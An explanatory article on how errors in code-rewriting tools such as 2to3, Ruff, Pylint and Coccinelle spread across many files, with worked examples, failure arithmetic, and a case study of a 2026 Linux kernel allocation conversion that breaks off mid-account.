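# Bugs in code-rewriting tools that are copied across thousands of files

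## Why does one bug in a code-rewriting tool matter more than one bug in a file?

A code-rewriting tool is a program that edits source code, either by fixed rules or with a language model. Programmers use one to make the same small change in many places, for instance when a library has renamed a function or a new version of a language has dropped some old syntax. A rule is an instruction that gives the tool a pattern to look for and the text to replace it with. A call site is a place in the code that uses a given function, which a rule may therefore edit. Much of this work is refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing its behaviour.

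Such tools are now common. Python came with 2to3, which converted programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Linux kernel developers regularly use Coccinelle to make large changes. Google's engineers built ClangMR for their C++ code. Wright, Jasper and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Large-Scale Automated Refactoring Using ClangMR* that finding and transforming code correctly can become harder as a codebase grows.

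Code-rewriting tools save labour because a programmer writes a rule once and the tool applies it to every match. *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (Allain, Blot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java check for a missing value, which a large project may need to change in hundreds or thousands of places. A slip while editing by hand damages one file, but a mistake in a rule may damage every file that the pattern matches, in a single run and before anyone has read the result.

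### How a tool rewrites code

Most rule-based tools first parse the source code into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the program fit together. The tool then searches the tree for the pattern, works out a replacement for each match, and writes the result back to the file. In the process described in *Clang Tool Refactoring*, a guide for developers of the Chromium browser, the tool only prints a list of edits, and another program applies them later. *Efficient Pattern Matching in Python* (2017) explains that 2to3 runs its rules one after another, so a later rule may work on code that an earlier one has already changed.

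Plain text substitution does not use the syntax tree. Suppose a programmer replaces `len(x) == 0`, a Python test for whether `x` is empty, with `not x` in every file. The substitution misses `len(x)==0`, which differs only in spacing, and `len(items) == 0`, which tests a different variable. It alters the phrase inside comments and error messages. It also turns `maxlen(x) == 0`, which calls a different function, into `maxnot x`, which is not valid Python. A more elaborate search pattern would fix some of these problems, but Allain and colleagues point out that text-level tools cannot capture the structure of a program and so may make unintended changes.

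In the syntax tree, `len(items) == 0` is a comparison with a one-argument call to `len` on the left and the number 0 on the right. A rule can describe that structure with a placeholder that matches any argument, and the replacement can reuse the placeholder. The rule matches the code regardless of spacing. It does not match text inside comments or strings, or calls to `maxlen`, which is a different name.

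The tree doesn't show what kind of value `items` will hold when the program runs, and Python source code often doesn't specify it. In C, programmers must declare the type of each variable, and Coccinelle uses these declarations. Its rules, called semantic patches, list lines to remove and add, but the tool also takes into account types and the order in which statements can run when it applies them, as *Advances in Semantic Patching for HPC-oriented Refactorings with Coccinelle* (2025) describes.

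Language models can edit code directly or write a rule for a conventional tool to apply. *Guided Generation of Linux Kernel Semantic Patches with Small Local Language Models* (2026) favours rules, because kernel maintainers already know how to read them and apply them across the whole kernel.

### A rule that is right for lists

Replacing `len(x) == 0` with `not x` is a realistic example. Python's official style guide recommends relying on the fact that empty sequences count as false. In *Refactor len(...) == 0 to not*, brettcannon proposed the replacement as a rule for Ruff, a program that checks Python code and can fix some of the problems it finds. Sourcery's *Simplify Length Comparison* documents a similar rule that shortens `len(list_of_hats) > 0` to `list_of_hats`. Ruff's rule PLC1802 turns `not len(x)` into `not x`, and PyTorch, a machine-learning library, enabled it for its own code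 in *Enable PLC1802 on ruff*.

The old and new forms always give the same result for a list. To evaluate `not x`, Python gets the truth value of `x` from its class's `__bool__` method if there is one, and otherwise from its length. Lists have no `__bool__`, so an empty list is false and every other list is true, even one whose only item is 0.

Arrays in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, follow a different convention. *Why are empty arrays False?* (Smith, 2017) quotes a message to the NumPy mailing list in which Michael Lamparski listed how NumPy assigns truth values to arrays. An array with one element takes its truth value from that element, so an array holding a single 0 is false although its length is 1. Asking for the truth value of an array with two elements raises an error.

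These cases call for two terms. A loud error shows itself at once, for example because the program no longer compiles or stops with a message. After a silent error the program still compiles and runs but does something different. The toy rule can produce either, depending on what `x` holds:

| Value of `x` | `len(x) == 0` | `not x` | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[]` (empty list) | True | True | none |
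| `[0]` (list) | False | False | none |
| `numpy.array([0])` | False | True | silent error |
| `numpy.array([0, 1])` | False | ValueError | loud error |
| `None` | TypeError | True | silent error: an exception disappears |

Suppose a program gathers measurements into an array and checks whether there are any before using them. After the edit, a single measurement of zero counts as no measurements. The edit is worse in one respect for `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. `None` has no length, so the old code stopped with a useful error, but the new code treats `None` like an empty list and carries on. If `None` meant that a file had failed to load, the program now reports that the file was empty.

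Whether anyone notices the bug therefore depends on the data. Tests that use arrays of two or more elements would stop with an error at the edited line, while tests that use only lists would pass. Even with those arrays, the error appears only when the line runs, because Python doesn't check for it beforehand. The library's behaviour can also change. *DeprecationWarning*, a thread on a software forum, reproduces a NumPy warning that testing the truth of an empty array will raise an error in future. The edited code would then fail on empty arrays, which it used to handle correctly.

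### Where the fault can lie

The toy rule's pattern matches any `x`, but its replacement is right only for some. Pylint, another Python checker, had the same fault, though it only advises the programmer to make the edit. In *len-as-sequence with numpy.arrays*, nschloe (2018) showed that the advice was wrong for an array holding one zero. A maintainer answered that a rule that works most of the time isn't wrong just because a few libraries behave oddly, and that users could switch it off locally. The reply was that NumPy is hardly a marginal library, and that most people don't know about the oddity and so wouldn't know to switch the rule off. The reply seems the better argument when a tool edits thousands of files, because users can switch a rule off in the right places only if they already know where it fails.

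The discussion resumed in 2020, when another user suggested that Pylint should not warn about any value whose class defines its own `__bool__`. This kind of test, which a tool runs before an edit to decide whether the edit is safe, is called a precondition. The maintainers later narrowed the check and closed the report, noting that the false alarms should be gone but that the check now missed some cases inside functions.

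Narrowing a pattern that matches too much can make it match too little, so the tool misses call sites it should rewrite. A missed call site keeps its old code, which is harmless if the change is only stylistic. But if the old function is about to be removed, every missed call site will fail. Ruff's PLC1802 rule, for example, missed `len` calls on variables that the program had assigned twice. The developers found this while fixing another problem in *Fix PLC1802 autofix creating a syntax error and mark autofix as unsafe*.

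Allain and colleagues observed both faults in rules that language models wrote from examples. They found an extreme case in rules from an older method, anti-unification, which keeps the structure that pieces of code share and puts placeholders where they differ. On 427 pairs of faulty and corrected Java code, all of the anti-unification rules ran without technical failure in two of the three rule languages, but they reproduced the human correction in fewer than 2% of cases, so the fact that a rule runs is very weak evidence that it is right. Part of the reason for the low rate is that the method cannot add new code and tends to produce patterns that fit almost anything.

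A third possibility is that the pattern is correct but the replacement is wrong. In PLC1802, Ruff's developers were repairing a replacement that left code Python could not parse. *Fix C420 to prepend whitespace when needed* dealt with a rule that could insert its new text without a space after the preceding word. Both errors are easy to notice. A less obvious one arose when Kaos599 (2025) extended Pylint's check to comparisons such as `len(x) == 0` and at first mishandled `1 <= len(x)`. Swapping the two sides without reversing the sign gives `len(x) <= 1`, which, unlike the original, is true of an empty list.

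Some replacements are correct except in edge cases. *The Ruff Linter*, the manual from Ruff's developer, Astral, describes a faster replacement for code that takes the first item of a collection. If the collection is empty, the old and new code raise different types of exception, so code elsewhere that catches the old exception may miss the new one. Astral labels that edit unsafe, and Ruff applies it only if the user asks. By contrast, Astral's *len-test (PLC1802)* marks the `len` edit as unsafe only where it would delete a comment, which is reasonable as long as Ruff correctly recognises which values are sequences.

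Finally, the fault can be in the code that the replacement calls. The bug report *Suggests a fix leading to RecursionError* (2024) describes a Ruff rule that replaces a loop-like expression with a call to `list()`. Python's `list()` calls an object's length method if there is one. If the edited line is part of that method, the two call each other until Python raises a `RecursionError`. `list()` works correctly here, and the rule's author had only overlooked how it works. The danger is greater when the called function is broken, as happened in a 2026 conversion of some 8,000 Linux kernel files. A reviewer can then read every edit without seeing the mistake, because it is in a function that the edits only call.

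### The arithmetic of correlated failure

Suppose a tool makes N = 10,000 edits, and each has a probability p = 0.001 of being wrong. The expected number of wrong edits is Np = 10 whether or not the errors are independent, so it is a poor guide to the risk.

If the edits fail independently, like separate slips by many careful people, the number of failures stays close to 10. The variance is Np(1 − p), or 9.99, so the standard deviation is about 3. About 96% of such runs would contain between 4 and 16 wrong edits, and about one in 22,000 would contain none.

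Now suppose all the edits depend on one rule that is either right everywhere or wrong everywhere, with a 99.9% chance of no failures and a 0.1% chance of 10,000. The expected number of failures is still 10, but no run produces a number close to that, and the standard deviation is about 316. Past success is also little reassurance, because a hundred different rules with these odds would have a 90% chance of all being right, and the next would still have a 0.1% chance of breaking every file.

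Failures that tend to occur together because they share a cause are correlated failures. Real cases mostly fall between the two extremes, and one formula covers the whole range:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Here r is the correlation between any two edits, from 0 for independent edits to 1 for edits that always succeed or fail together. The variance is the sum of p(1 − p) for each edit and 2rp(1 − p) for each pair of edits. With 10,000 edits there are almost 50 million pairs, so the pairs can contribute far more than the individual edits even when r is tiny.

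| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the number of failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.0001 | 4.5 |
| 0.001 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 316 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to detect by comparing a few pairs of edits, yet it multiplies the standard deviation by ten. Planners of clinical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment use the same bracketed factor to decide how many patients they need. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* warns that with large groups, the factor can matter a good deal even when the correlation is small. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* discusses similar models for loans that default together.

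Describing the whole pattern of outcomes requires a fuller model than the variance alone. A common choice is the beta-binomial distribution, in which each run draws its own failure rate at random and all the edits in the run share it. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) gives the formula above for this distribution. With r = 0.01, about 63% of runs would have no failures, and the remaining runs would average about 27. These figures are worked examples, not measurements of any tool. The toy rule's failures would be more clustered, since they would be concentrated where a project uses arrays.

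A shared cause is also easier to find, because when a rule is wrong everywhere, carefully reading one edit is often enough to expose the fault. If errors were instead independent and affected one edit in a thousand, a reviewer who read 100 random edits would have less than a 10% chance of finding any, and finding one would not help locate the others. The report to Pylint needed only a one-element array to show what was wrong with the advice for every program that uses NumPy. Ruff's developers fixed the PLC1802 rule itself and added a test to keep the fault from returning, which protected every later run.

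Files that a tool has already edited are harder to fix. The toy rule replaces `len(x) == 0` with `not x`, which looks exactly like a `not x` that a programmer wrote on purpose. Running the corrected rule on those files changes nothing, because its pattern no longer matches. Someone has to restore the old files first, or work from a saved list of the edits.

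## What did Python's 2to3 converter get wrong, and why?

Python 3.0, released in December 2008, could not run most Python 2 programs because its developers had deliberately changed the language. `print` became a function, dividing two whole numbers could give a fraction, and quoted strings held text instead of bytes. The developers provided 2to3 to convert old programs, either one file or a whole directory at a time. By default it only printed the proposed edits. The `-w` option wrote them to the files and kept backups of the originals.

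2to3's developers called its rules "fixers". The Python documentation's *2to3* page lists 52 fixers, four of them optional, and says they will handle almost all code. Many are simple. For example, one changes `d.has_key(k)` to `k in d`, and another changes the old "not equal" sign `<>` to `!=`.

*Porting to Python 3* (Ronacher, 2010) gives a short fixer written for Jinja 2, a library that fills in templates. The fixer matches any function definition in the syntax tree that has the name `__unicode__` and one parameter, and renames the function to `__str__`. It does not check what the function returns or which other functions the class contains. 2to3's standard fixers work the same way, and none of them has any information about types.

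### Division

In Python 2, `5 / 2` gives 2, because dividing one integer by another rounds down. In Python 3 it gives 2.5, and rounding down needs a different operator, `//`. 2to3 has no fixer for division, so it leaves each `/` unchanged, even where Python 3 gives a different result. Rødseth (2011), in *2to3 and integer division*, reported that 2to3 had failed to change `half = self.maxstars / 2` to `half = self.maxstars // 2`.

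Dickinson (2011) replied that `self.maxstars` might hold a fractional number, in which case `/` would be right, and that 2to3 had no way to tell. Programmers can avoid the problem by writing `//` in their Python 2 code wherever they mean integer division. Winter (2008), in *2to3 doesn't correct divisions*, had already explained that 2to3 does no type inference, so it can't use the rest of a program to work out what kind of value a variable holds. A fixer could deal with divisions between two numbers written directly in the code, but Winter expected those to be very rare.

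The mistake usually produces no error message. Python 3 stops with an error if the program uses `half` as a list position, which must be an integer. Otherwise the fraction passes into later calculations. Xia reported a program that printed 1366 in Python 2 and 1197.1463275484991 after conversion, and traced the difference to the line `integer /= 10`. theeshallnotknowethme (2021), in *2to3 does not support integer division fixing*, ran 2to3 on `x = 2 ** 8 / 5 / 7`, which gives 7 in Python 2 and about 7.31 in Python 3. 2to3 reported that no files needed to be modified.

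Changing every `/` to `//` would have been no safer, since `7.5 / 2` is 3.75 but `7.5 // 2` is 3.0. Apache Beam's *Fix over-aggressive division futurization* describes how developers of the data-processing system changed `/` to `//` in some divisions of fractional numbers, again causing silent errors. A developer noticed the problem in small performance tests and asked for an audit of the rest of the code.

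Two methods avoid guessing. Hettinger (2009), in *2to3 doesn't correct divisions*, favoured Python 2's `-3` option, which prints a warning when a running program divides one integer by another. The types are known by then, but the option can warn only about lines that run, so this method depends on good tests. The other method postpones the decision until the converted program runs. The `future` package's fixer *fix division safe* replaces each old division with a call to `old_div`, which behaves as `/` did in Python 2. The converted program gives the same results but is slower and harder to read.

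2to3 made this kind of trade-off elsewhere. In Python 2, `zip`, which pairs up the items of two lists, returned a list. In Python 3 it returns an iterator, which produces its items one at a time and only once. 2to3 changes `pairs = zip(names, scores)` to `pairs = list(zip(names, scores))`. Without the added `list()`, a program that looped over `pairs` twice would get nothing the second time, with no error message. The fixers for `map`, `filter`, `range` and the methods that list a dictionary's contents also add `list()`. The extra list uses time and memory, often unnecessarily, but it preserves the old behaviour whatever the arguments are, so the fixer doesn't need type information.

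### Bytes and text

Quoted strings caused more trouble than division. In Python 2, an ordinary string such as `'GIF'` was a sequence of bytes, and programmers used such strings for both text and raw data such as images. In Python 3, the same string is text, and raw data needs the prefix `b`, as in `b'GIF'`. 2to3 cannot tell which use the programmer intended, so it leaves ordinary strings unchanged, and Python 3 treats them all as text. The Porting Guide, a manual for moving code to Python 3, lists no fixer for this problem and rates it very common.

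If a program reads a file as bytes and checks `data[:3] == 'GIF'`, 2to3 leaves the check unchanged. Python 3 never treats bytes and text as equal, so the converted program silently stops recognising GIF images. Joining bytes and text, as in `'GIF' + data`, raises an error.

Dive Into Python 3's *Case Study* converts chardet, a library that guesses a text's character encoding, to Python 3. After 2to3 modified 29 of the library's files, the author ran the test suite repeatedly, fixing each error that stopped it. Nine errors appeared in turn, five of them caused by Python 3's separation of bytes and text. For example, 2to3 left the line `self._mLastChar = ''` unchanged, but it needed to be `self._mLastChar = b''`. After that fix, the next run stopped at the same place because taking a single item from a byte string gives a number in Python 3, not a one-character string. Several of these errors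 occurred in more than one file, and the author found the other places by searching the whole library for the same expression.

All nine errors caused visible failures, though partly by luck. A function for Japanese text contained the test `aStr[0] == '\202'`, which in Python 3 would have been silently false for every byte. An earlier line in the function happened to compare the same values with `>=`, which Python 3 does not allow between a number and text, so the program stopped there.

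The author then introduced a silent error while fixing by hand what 2to3 had left undone. Python reads the digits in `'\202'` as octal, so the character has the value 130, but the new line compares the byte with decimal 202. The function can therefore no longer recognise hiragana, one of the Japanese scripts, in text that uses the Shift-JIS encoding. A later release of chardet still has the comparison with 202.

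### Wrong and incomplete replacements

Some fixers put in code that was wrong, or changed only part of what they needed to change:

| Python 2 code | After 2to3 | Effect in Python 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `Cookie.Cookie('abc')` | `http.cookies.Cookie('abc')` | loud: the class does not exist |
| `sys.maxint` | `sys.maxsize` | silent where the two values differ |
| `raise errors, 'bad'` (`errors` is a tuple) | `raise errors('bad')` | usually loud: the wrong exception |
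| `import cPickle`, then `blah = cPickle` | `import pickle`, then `blah = cPickle` | loud: unknown name |
| `izip(a, b).next()` | `next(izip(a, b))` | loud: unknown name |

The first error arose because the fixer changed the module name to `http.cookies` without accounting for the old class `Cookie`, which the new module lacked. The right replacement was `http.cookies.SimpleCookie`, as Kumaran (2009) pointed out in *2to3 wont convert Cookie.Cookie properly*.

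`sys.maxint` was the largest ordinary integer in Python 2. Python 3 integers have no such limit, and `sys.maxsize` is the maximum length of a list. The two numbers are equal on 64-bit Linux, but on 64-bit Windows `sys.maxsize` is about four billion times larger. A program that only needs a very large number will still work, but one that stores the value in a 32-bit field will not. A developer who tests on Linux would not see the difference.

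2to3 has a documented error in how it converts `raise`. Python 2 accepted a tuple, a fixed group of values, in place of an exception and used its first item. The converted line tries to call the tuple as if it were a function, which raises a `TypeError`. The failure is easy to notice unless the surrounding code catches `TypeError`.

In the `cPickle` example, the fixer renamed the module where the program imported it but missed a later use of the old name. Arahesis reported the fault (*2to3*, 2011), and another developer then found that it affected two published packages, distutils2 and poster.

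The last row shows one fixer interfering with another. Peric (2011), in *itertools fixer fails*, noticed that 2to3 had left the old function `izip` in a converted line. While rewriting `.next()`, one fixer had removed a syntax tree node that the `izip` fixer needed in order to match. A third fixer removes the import of `izip`, so the remaining call refers to an undefined name. Each fixer's edit is sensible on its own, and testing them separately would not have exposed the fault.

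A replacement can also be right in general and wrong inside one particular function. 2to3 changes `unicode`, Python 2's name for its text type, to `str`. Ronacher's classes contained a method that used it:

```python
# Python 2
def __str__(self):
    return unicode(self).encode('utf-8')

# after 2to3
def __str__(self):
    return str(self).encode('utf-8')
```

In the original code, `unicode(self)` calls a different method, `__unicode__`. In the converted code, `str(self)` calls `__str__` again, so the method keeps calling itself until Python stops it, much as in the Ruff bug with `list()`. Ronacher wrote the extra fixer to prevent this. It renames `__unicode__` to `__str__`, which leaves the class with two methods of the same name, and Python uses whichever is defined last. The fixer therefore works for classes that define `__unicode__` second, as Ronacher's did, but in a class with the opposite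 order, Python would use the broken method.

### Imports that depend on the folder

In Python 2, `import datetime` could mean either a file in the same package or the standard module for dates. Python 3 requires `from . import datetime` for the local file. 2to3 chooses between them by checking the files around the program. Regebro (2013), in *stdlib import mistaken for local by import_fixer*, found that 2to3 treated an ordinary folder named `datetime` as the local module, even if the folder held no Python code. 2to3 then changed `import datetime` to `from . import datetime`, and the program could no longer access the standard module.

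This error causes a visible failure, though it may take a while to appear. From version 3.3, Python accepts an ordinary folder as a package, so the import succeeds and the program fails only when it tries to use something that the folder does not contain. A Python 2 package always contains a file called `__init__.py`, so Regebro proposed that the fixer check for that file before rewriting the import. 2to3 also made the opposite error. If a local module had not yet been compiled, 2to3 did not find it and treated the import as a standard one.

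Kern (2010) reported a bug caused by two edits interacting. 2to3 should change `from cStringIO import StringIO` to `from io import StringIO`, but if the package had its own module called `io`, the result was `from .io import StringIO`, which refers to the wrong module. The original line was unambiguous until one fixer introduced the name `io`. In a 2016 exchange on a Python mailing list, a user showed that 2to3 had turned `import py2exe.mf as modulefinder` into invalid Python. The dot in the name ruled out a local import, but the fixer did not take this into account.

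Results like these depend on the computer as well as the code. The same file can convert correctly in one folder and wrongly in another, so a developer trying to reproduce a user's error may not see it.

### Running 2to3 twice

bers (2019) ran 2to3 on a file that contained `print 1, 2`. The first run produced `print(1, 2)`, which is correct. A second run produced `print((1, 2))`, and the program's output changed from `1 2` to `(1, 2)`. This is a silent error.

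The second edit would be right for a Python 2 program. In Python 2, `print` is a statement, not a function, so the parentheses in `print(1, 2)` form a tuple and the output is `(1, 2)`. To keep that output in Python 3, the converted line needs a second pair of parentheses. The line `print(1, 2)` is valid in both languages but means different things, and 2to3 treats its input as Python 2.

Programmers could avoid the problem with the option `-p`, which makes 2to3 treat `print` as a function. 2to3 also does this when a file contains the line `from __future__ import print_function`, which enables the new `print` in Python 2. But another fixer deletes that line because Python 3 doesn't need it, so the line can't prevent the problem when 2to3 is run a second time.

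A worse error would occur if 2to3 were run twice on the same program. Python 2 had a function `raw_input()`, which returned what the user typed, and a function `input()`, which ran what the user typed as Python code. In Python 3, `input()` only returns the text. According to its documentation, 2to3 changes `raw_input()` to `input()`, and changes `input()` to `eval(input())` to keep the old behaviour. The first run would therefore turn `raw_input()` into `input()`, and the second would turn that into `eval(input())`, so anyone who could type into the program could run code.

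Alush-Aben (2018), in *Double parenthesis in print function running 2to3 in already correct call*, had reported a milder version, in which the extra parentheses didn't affect the output. vstinner (2019), a Python developer, suggested closing that report without a fix, arguing that 2to3 was meant to convert a whole code base at once and that occasional useless edits were a reasonable trade-off. That is a fair answer to Alush-Aben, but the edit that bers reported was harmful. Files can also easily be run through 2to3 twice, for instance when somebody converts a directory that already contains a few converted files.

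### What became of the bug reports

People found most of these errors when they converted their own programs and ran them. 2to3 had its own tests, but they did not always help. In the 2008 Python-Dev thread *Can someone check my lib2to3 change for fix_imports?*, one developer pointed out that the test for the fixer that renames modules was disabled. When another developer enabled it, the test failed under Python 2.5.

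Some reports stayed open for more than a decade. Kumaran described the `Cookie` error in April 2009, and a developer agreed that it needed a new fixer. Another wrote in 2010 that one already existed. In 2013 a third person proposed closing the report, but Kumaran ran 2to3 again and got the same wrong result. For the `izip` error, a developer attached a working patch within three weeks, but the report was still open in 2019.

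On 20 October 2021 Katriel (2021) closed Regebro's report as "wont fix" and linked it to a general entry for abandoned 2to3 issues. The `Cookie` and `cPickle` reports ended the same way that day. Langa (2021) told the latest person to ask about division that 2to3 would get no new fixers. Smith (2022), in *Bugs of 2to3 on built-in function or types(classes)*, closed another report, saying that 2to3 "does not understand logic" and was meant only for code written purely for Python 2.

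The developers closed these reports because they were retiring the whole tool, though some of the errors were easier to fix than others. Fixing division required type information that 2to3 lacked, while fixing the `Cookie` error required changing one name. According to the Python documentation, Python 3.9 had moved to a more flexible parser, and 2to3's older one could not read some of the syntax that Python 3.10 introduced. The developers formally deprecated 2to3 in Python 3.11 and removed it in Python 3.13.

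### Conversion during installation

Many package authors never converted their files because they wanted to support both versions of Python from one set of source files. Packaging tools could run 2to3 for them. Distribute, an offshoot of the standard packaging tool setuptools that later merged back into it, introduced a setting called `use_2to3`. When this was on, Distribute copied the Python 2 files to a build directory and converted the copies. If the author published the package as source code, the conversion ran on the computer of each person who installed it.

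An error in a fixer could therefore reach users through packages whose authors had not looked at the converted code. 2to3 came with Python, so the available fixers depended on the user's Python version. A user's error message could also include a line that was not in the author's files. Authors could get some protection by using Distribute to run their package's tests on the converted copy. Distribute also let them leave out particular fixers, and the sample configuration in its manual leaves out the import fixer.

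The conversion step itself could fail. In *On packages supporting Python 2 and 3*, Jones describes a strange error deep inside 2to3 caused by `print` statements in the package's documentation. Jones also had to run the build command explicitly before installing, or the unconverted code would be installed for Python 3. Distribute reconverted a file only if its source had changed, and its manual advised package authors to delete the build directory whenever code seemed unconverted.

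Developers' opinion turned against the method. The Python 3.2 documentation had already warned that developers would have to repeat the translation constantly, and that on a large code base this would be like waiting for a compiler. In *setuptools and use_2to3* (Moore, 2013), one developer described a consensus that it was better to write code that ran unchanged on both Python 2 and Python 3. The Setuptools manual later strongly recommended the same.

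Setuptools caused another shared failure in 2021 by the way it dropped support for 2to3. According to the changelog that PyUp reproduces, version 58.0.0 removed support for 2to3 during builds. It did not reject packages that requested it. Lightrun's *Should fail hard when installing packages that want 2to3* shows that a package called demjson appeared to install successfully but raised a syntax error when first imported, because its code was still Python 2. From version 58.0.2, the build stopped at once if a package requested 2to3. The developers of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, listed 15 packages that still relied on setuptools to run 2to3, including the widely used beautifulsoup, feedparser and nose.

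### Mercurial's loader

Mercurial, a version control system written in Python, had the bytes problem on a large scale. Nearly all of its strings are bytes because it has to store and transmit files exactly as they are. Before Mercurial could run on Python 3, almost every quoted string in its code needed the prefix `b`. The project's leader did not want to impose that on developers still working in Python 2. The edit would also have made many lines too long and cluttered the record of who last changed each line.

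In July 2016 Gregory Szorc, one of the maintainers, added a loader that made the edits in memory. Szorc explains how it works in *from __past__ import bytes_literals* (2017). When Python 3 imports one of Mercurial's own modules, the loader reads the file and splits it into tokens, the smallest units of the language, such as names, strings and brackets. It adds `b` to the strings that have no prefix, rejoins the tokens and passes the result to Python to compile. Python saves the compiled version, so later imports skip these steps. The files on disk remain ordinary Python 2 code.

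This arrangement avoids having to correct files that a tool has already edited. When the developers changed one of the loader's rules, the loader discarded the saved versions and applied the new rule to the original text at the next import. A mistake in a rule still affected every module, but the developers could fix it with one edit.

Mercurial's loader treated every string without a prefix as bytes, whereas 2to3 in effect treated every string as text. For Mercurial, the loader's assumption was right far more often, but not always. Szorc (2020), in *Mercurial's Journey to and Reflections on Python 3*, recalls that many functions in Python 3's standard library accepted only text. Python 3 also requires text for the names of arguments that a program passes to a function as a dictionary, which nobody had foreseen. The developers wrote functions to convert these names between bytes and text,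 and they marked individual strings with the prefix `r` so that the loader would leave them as text. In August 2016 Mercurial's *py3* proposed exempting whole modules from the loader's rule because almost all their strings had to be text.

The loader did nothing about division. In *py3*, pulkit (2018) changed integer divisions to `//` by hand on 18 February 2018, submitted another patch for the same problem six days later, and was still correcting a few more divisions in late November.

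The developers used tests to guide most of the work. In November 2017 Szorc extended Mercurial's test program to count the errors in each run and list the most frequent first. This is useful when errors share a cause, because one fix can clear many failures. In 2019 a new system ran the tests on four versions of Python 3 and on Windows, and the developers discovered that Windows was far behind. They inserted the `b` prefixes directly into the source files, then removed the loader that October. In November they released the first version of Mercurial to support Python 3.

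In 2020, Szorc still thought the loader had been the right choice because it let the conversion proceed without holding up other work, but was less sure about changing every string first and undoing the exceptions afterwards. The whole test suite passed on Python 3 by then, but Szorc expected users to find "a long tail of miscellaneous bugs" for years. The tests did not cover all the code, and even complete coverage would not try every kind of value that a line might receive. Szorc made this forecast two months after the release, when few users had switched. Some developers had begun to add type annotations, which state what kind of value each variable should hold, and a program that checks them had already found a few bugs.

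## How did a conversion of 8,000 Linux kernel files spread a broken function?

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is mostly written in C, whose type declarations supply much of the information that 2to3 lacked. In February 2026 the kernel developer Kees Cook used Coccinelle to change how code throughout the kernel requests memory. The change covered 8,007 files and almost 20,000 call sites (Cook, 2026, *kmalloc_obj branch for v7.0-rc1*). Nearly all the edits were correct, but one of the functions they introduced, `kmalloc_flex()`, rejected valid requests, and kernels that relied on it failed to start.

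### The old and new calls

Kernel code usually gets memory by calling `kmalloc()` with a number of bytes. `kmalloc()` returns a `void *`, a pointer with no particular type, and C lets the program store it in a pointer variable of any type. If a programmer passes the size of one structure but stores the result as a pointer to a larger one, the compiler accepts the code, and the program may later write past the end of the allocated memory.

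The new functions take a type, or a variable of that type, instead of a size. They return a pointer to the same type, so the compiler can detect a mismatch. Cook, in *treewide: Replace kmalloc with kmalloc_obj for non-scalar types*, describes three kinds of replacement. These examples come from the converted files:

| Memory requested | Old call | New call |
|---|---|---|
| one structure | `kmalloc(sizeof(*aper), GFP_KERNEL)` | `kmalloc_obj(*aper, GFP_KERNEL)` |
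| an array | `kvmalloc_array(nsops, sizeof(*sops), GFP_KERNEL)` | `kvmalloc_objs(*sops, nsops, GFP_KERNEL)` |
| a structure with a flexible array | `kmalloc(struct_size(b, data, size), GFP_KERNEL)` | `kmalloc_flex(*b, data, size, GFP_KERNEL)` |

A flexible array is an array at the end of a structure, and the program chooses the array's length when it requests memory for the structure. `GFP_KERNEL` is the most common setting for how the kernel may find that memory.

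The new functions are stricter about types, so some existing code would no longer have compiled. Cook had spent four kernel releases correcting that code before the conversion. Most of the type mismatches were harmless, such as those between two different structures that happened to have the same size, but in one place the old code had requested too little memory.

### The Coccinelle script

The conversion script, *kmalloc objs.cocci*, includes this rule for a single structure, with a minus sign before the line to remove and a plus sign before the line to add:

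```
- ALLOC((sizeof(TYPE)), GFP)
+ ALLOC_OBJ(TYPE, GFP)
```

The names in capitals are placeholders. `TYPE` matches any type and `GFP` matches any expression, while `ALLOC` matches only `kmalloc` and three related functions. Coccinelle forms the new function's name by adding `_obj` to the old one. The new names for the array functions are less regular (`kcalloc`, for example, becomes `kzalloc_objs`), so a short Python function in the script supplies them.

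Much of the script lists calls to leave alone. A pattern without plus or minus signs matches code without changing it, and Coccinelle uses the first alternative that matches. An exclusion placed before a general replacement therefore leaves matching calls unchanged. The script excludes most requests for memory to hold integers or text because Cook had found that many of them needed checking one at a time. These exclusions depend on the type of the variable that receives the memory, so Coccinelle also reads the header files, where C programmers keep many of their declarations.

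The list of exclusions was still changing on 9 February, the day of the first request to merge the new functions. Cook added the character type `wchar_t` that day, after finding a case in the code for s390 mainframes over the weekend.

### The inverted test

A structure with a flexible array often has a counter, a separate field that stores the array's length. If the counter occupies one byte, it cannot hold a number above 255. Cook designed `kmalloc_flex()` to set the counter automatically and to refuse a request if the length would not fit. In simplified form, this part of its code made the decision:

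```c
if (overflows_flex_counter_type(type, array, count))
        result = NULL;
else
        result = kmalloc(size, flags);
```

If the test in the first line is true, the code logs a warning and returns `NULL`, which tells the caller that it has no memory. Otherwise it requests the memory as usual. Cook's definition of the test, also simplified, was:

```c
#define overflows_flex_counter_type(type, array, count) \
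        (!overflows_type(count, counter_type_of(array)))
```

`overflows_type()` is true if the count is too large for the counter. The `!` means "not", so the complete test is true if the count fits. Suppose the counter occupies one byte and the program requests 10 items. `overflows_type()` is false, the `!` makes the result true, and `kmalloc_flex()` rejects the request. A request for 300 items would succeed, although the counter cannot store 300.

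Cook explained that the test returned true if the counter could represent the count, as documented. At some point Cook had given it a name that suggested the opposite, and had then used it as if the name were accurate. The Coccinelle rule was sound, and the fault was in code that the rule's replacement called.

### From one refused request to a kernel that could not start

Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, merged the conversion at 11:02 a.m. Pacific time on 21 February. He announced it at 11:49 in *kmalloc_obj treewide refactor for v7.0-rc1* (Torvalds, 2026), after looking through the changed lines and finding most of them more readable than before.

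At 12:16 Torvalds reported two strange warnings from a build with Clang, one of the two main compilers for the kernel. They came from objtool, a program that checks the compiled code, and concerned functions that register and remove network devices. The file `net/core/dev.c` contained two `kmalloc_flex()` edits. Torvalds undid both on a hunch, and the warnings disappeared. Further tests narrowed the cause to this edit (here `n` is short for `nr_cpu_ids`):

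```diff
-	return kmalloc(struct_size_t(struct flush_backlogs, w, n),
-		       GFP_KERNEL);
+	return kmalloc_flex(struct flush_backlogs, w, n, GFP_KERNEL);
```

Nothing is wrong with the edit itself, and Torvalds suspected the compiler. That was reasonable, since Cook's request had described a real Clang bug that the conversion had exposed. By 14:33 Torvalds had read the compiled code and worked out how one memory request could affect functions elsewhere in the file:

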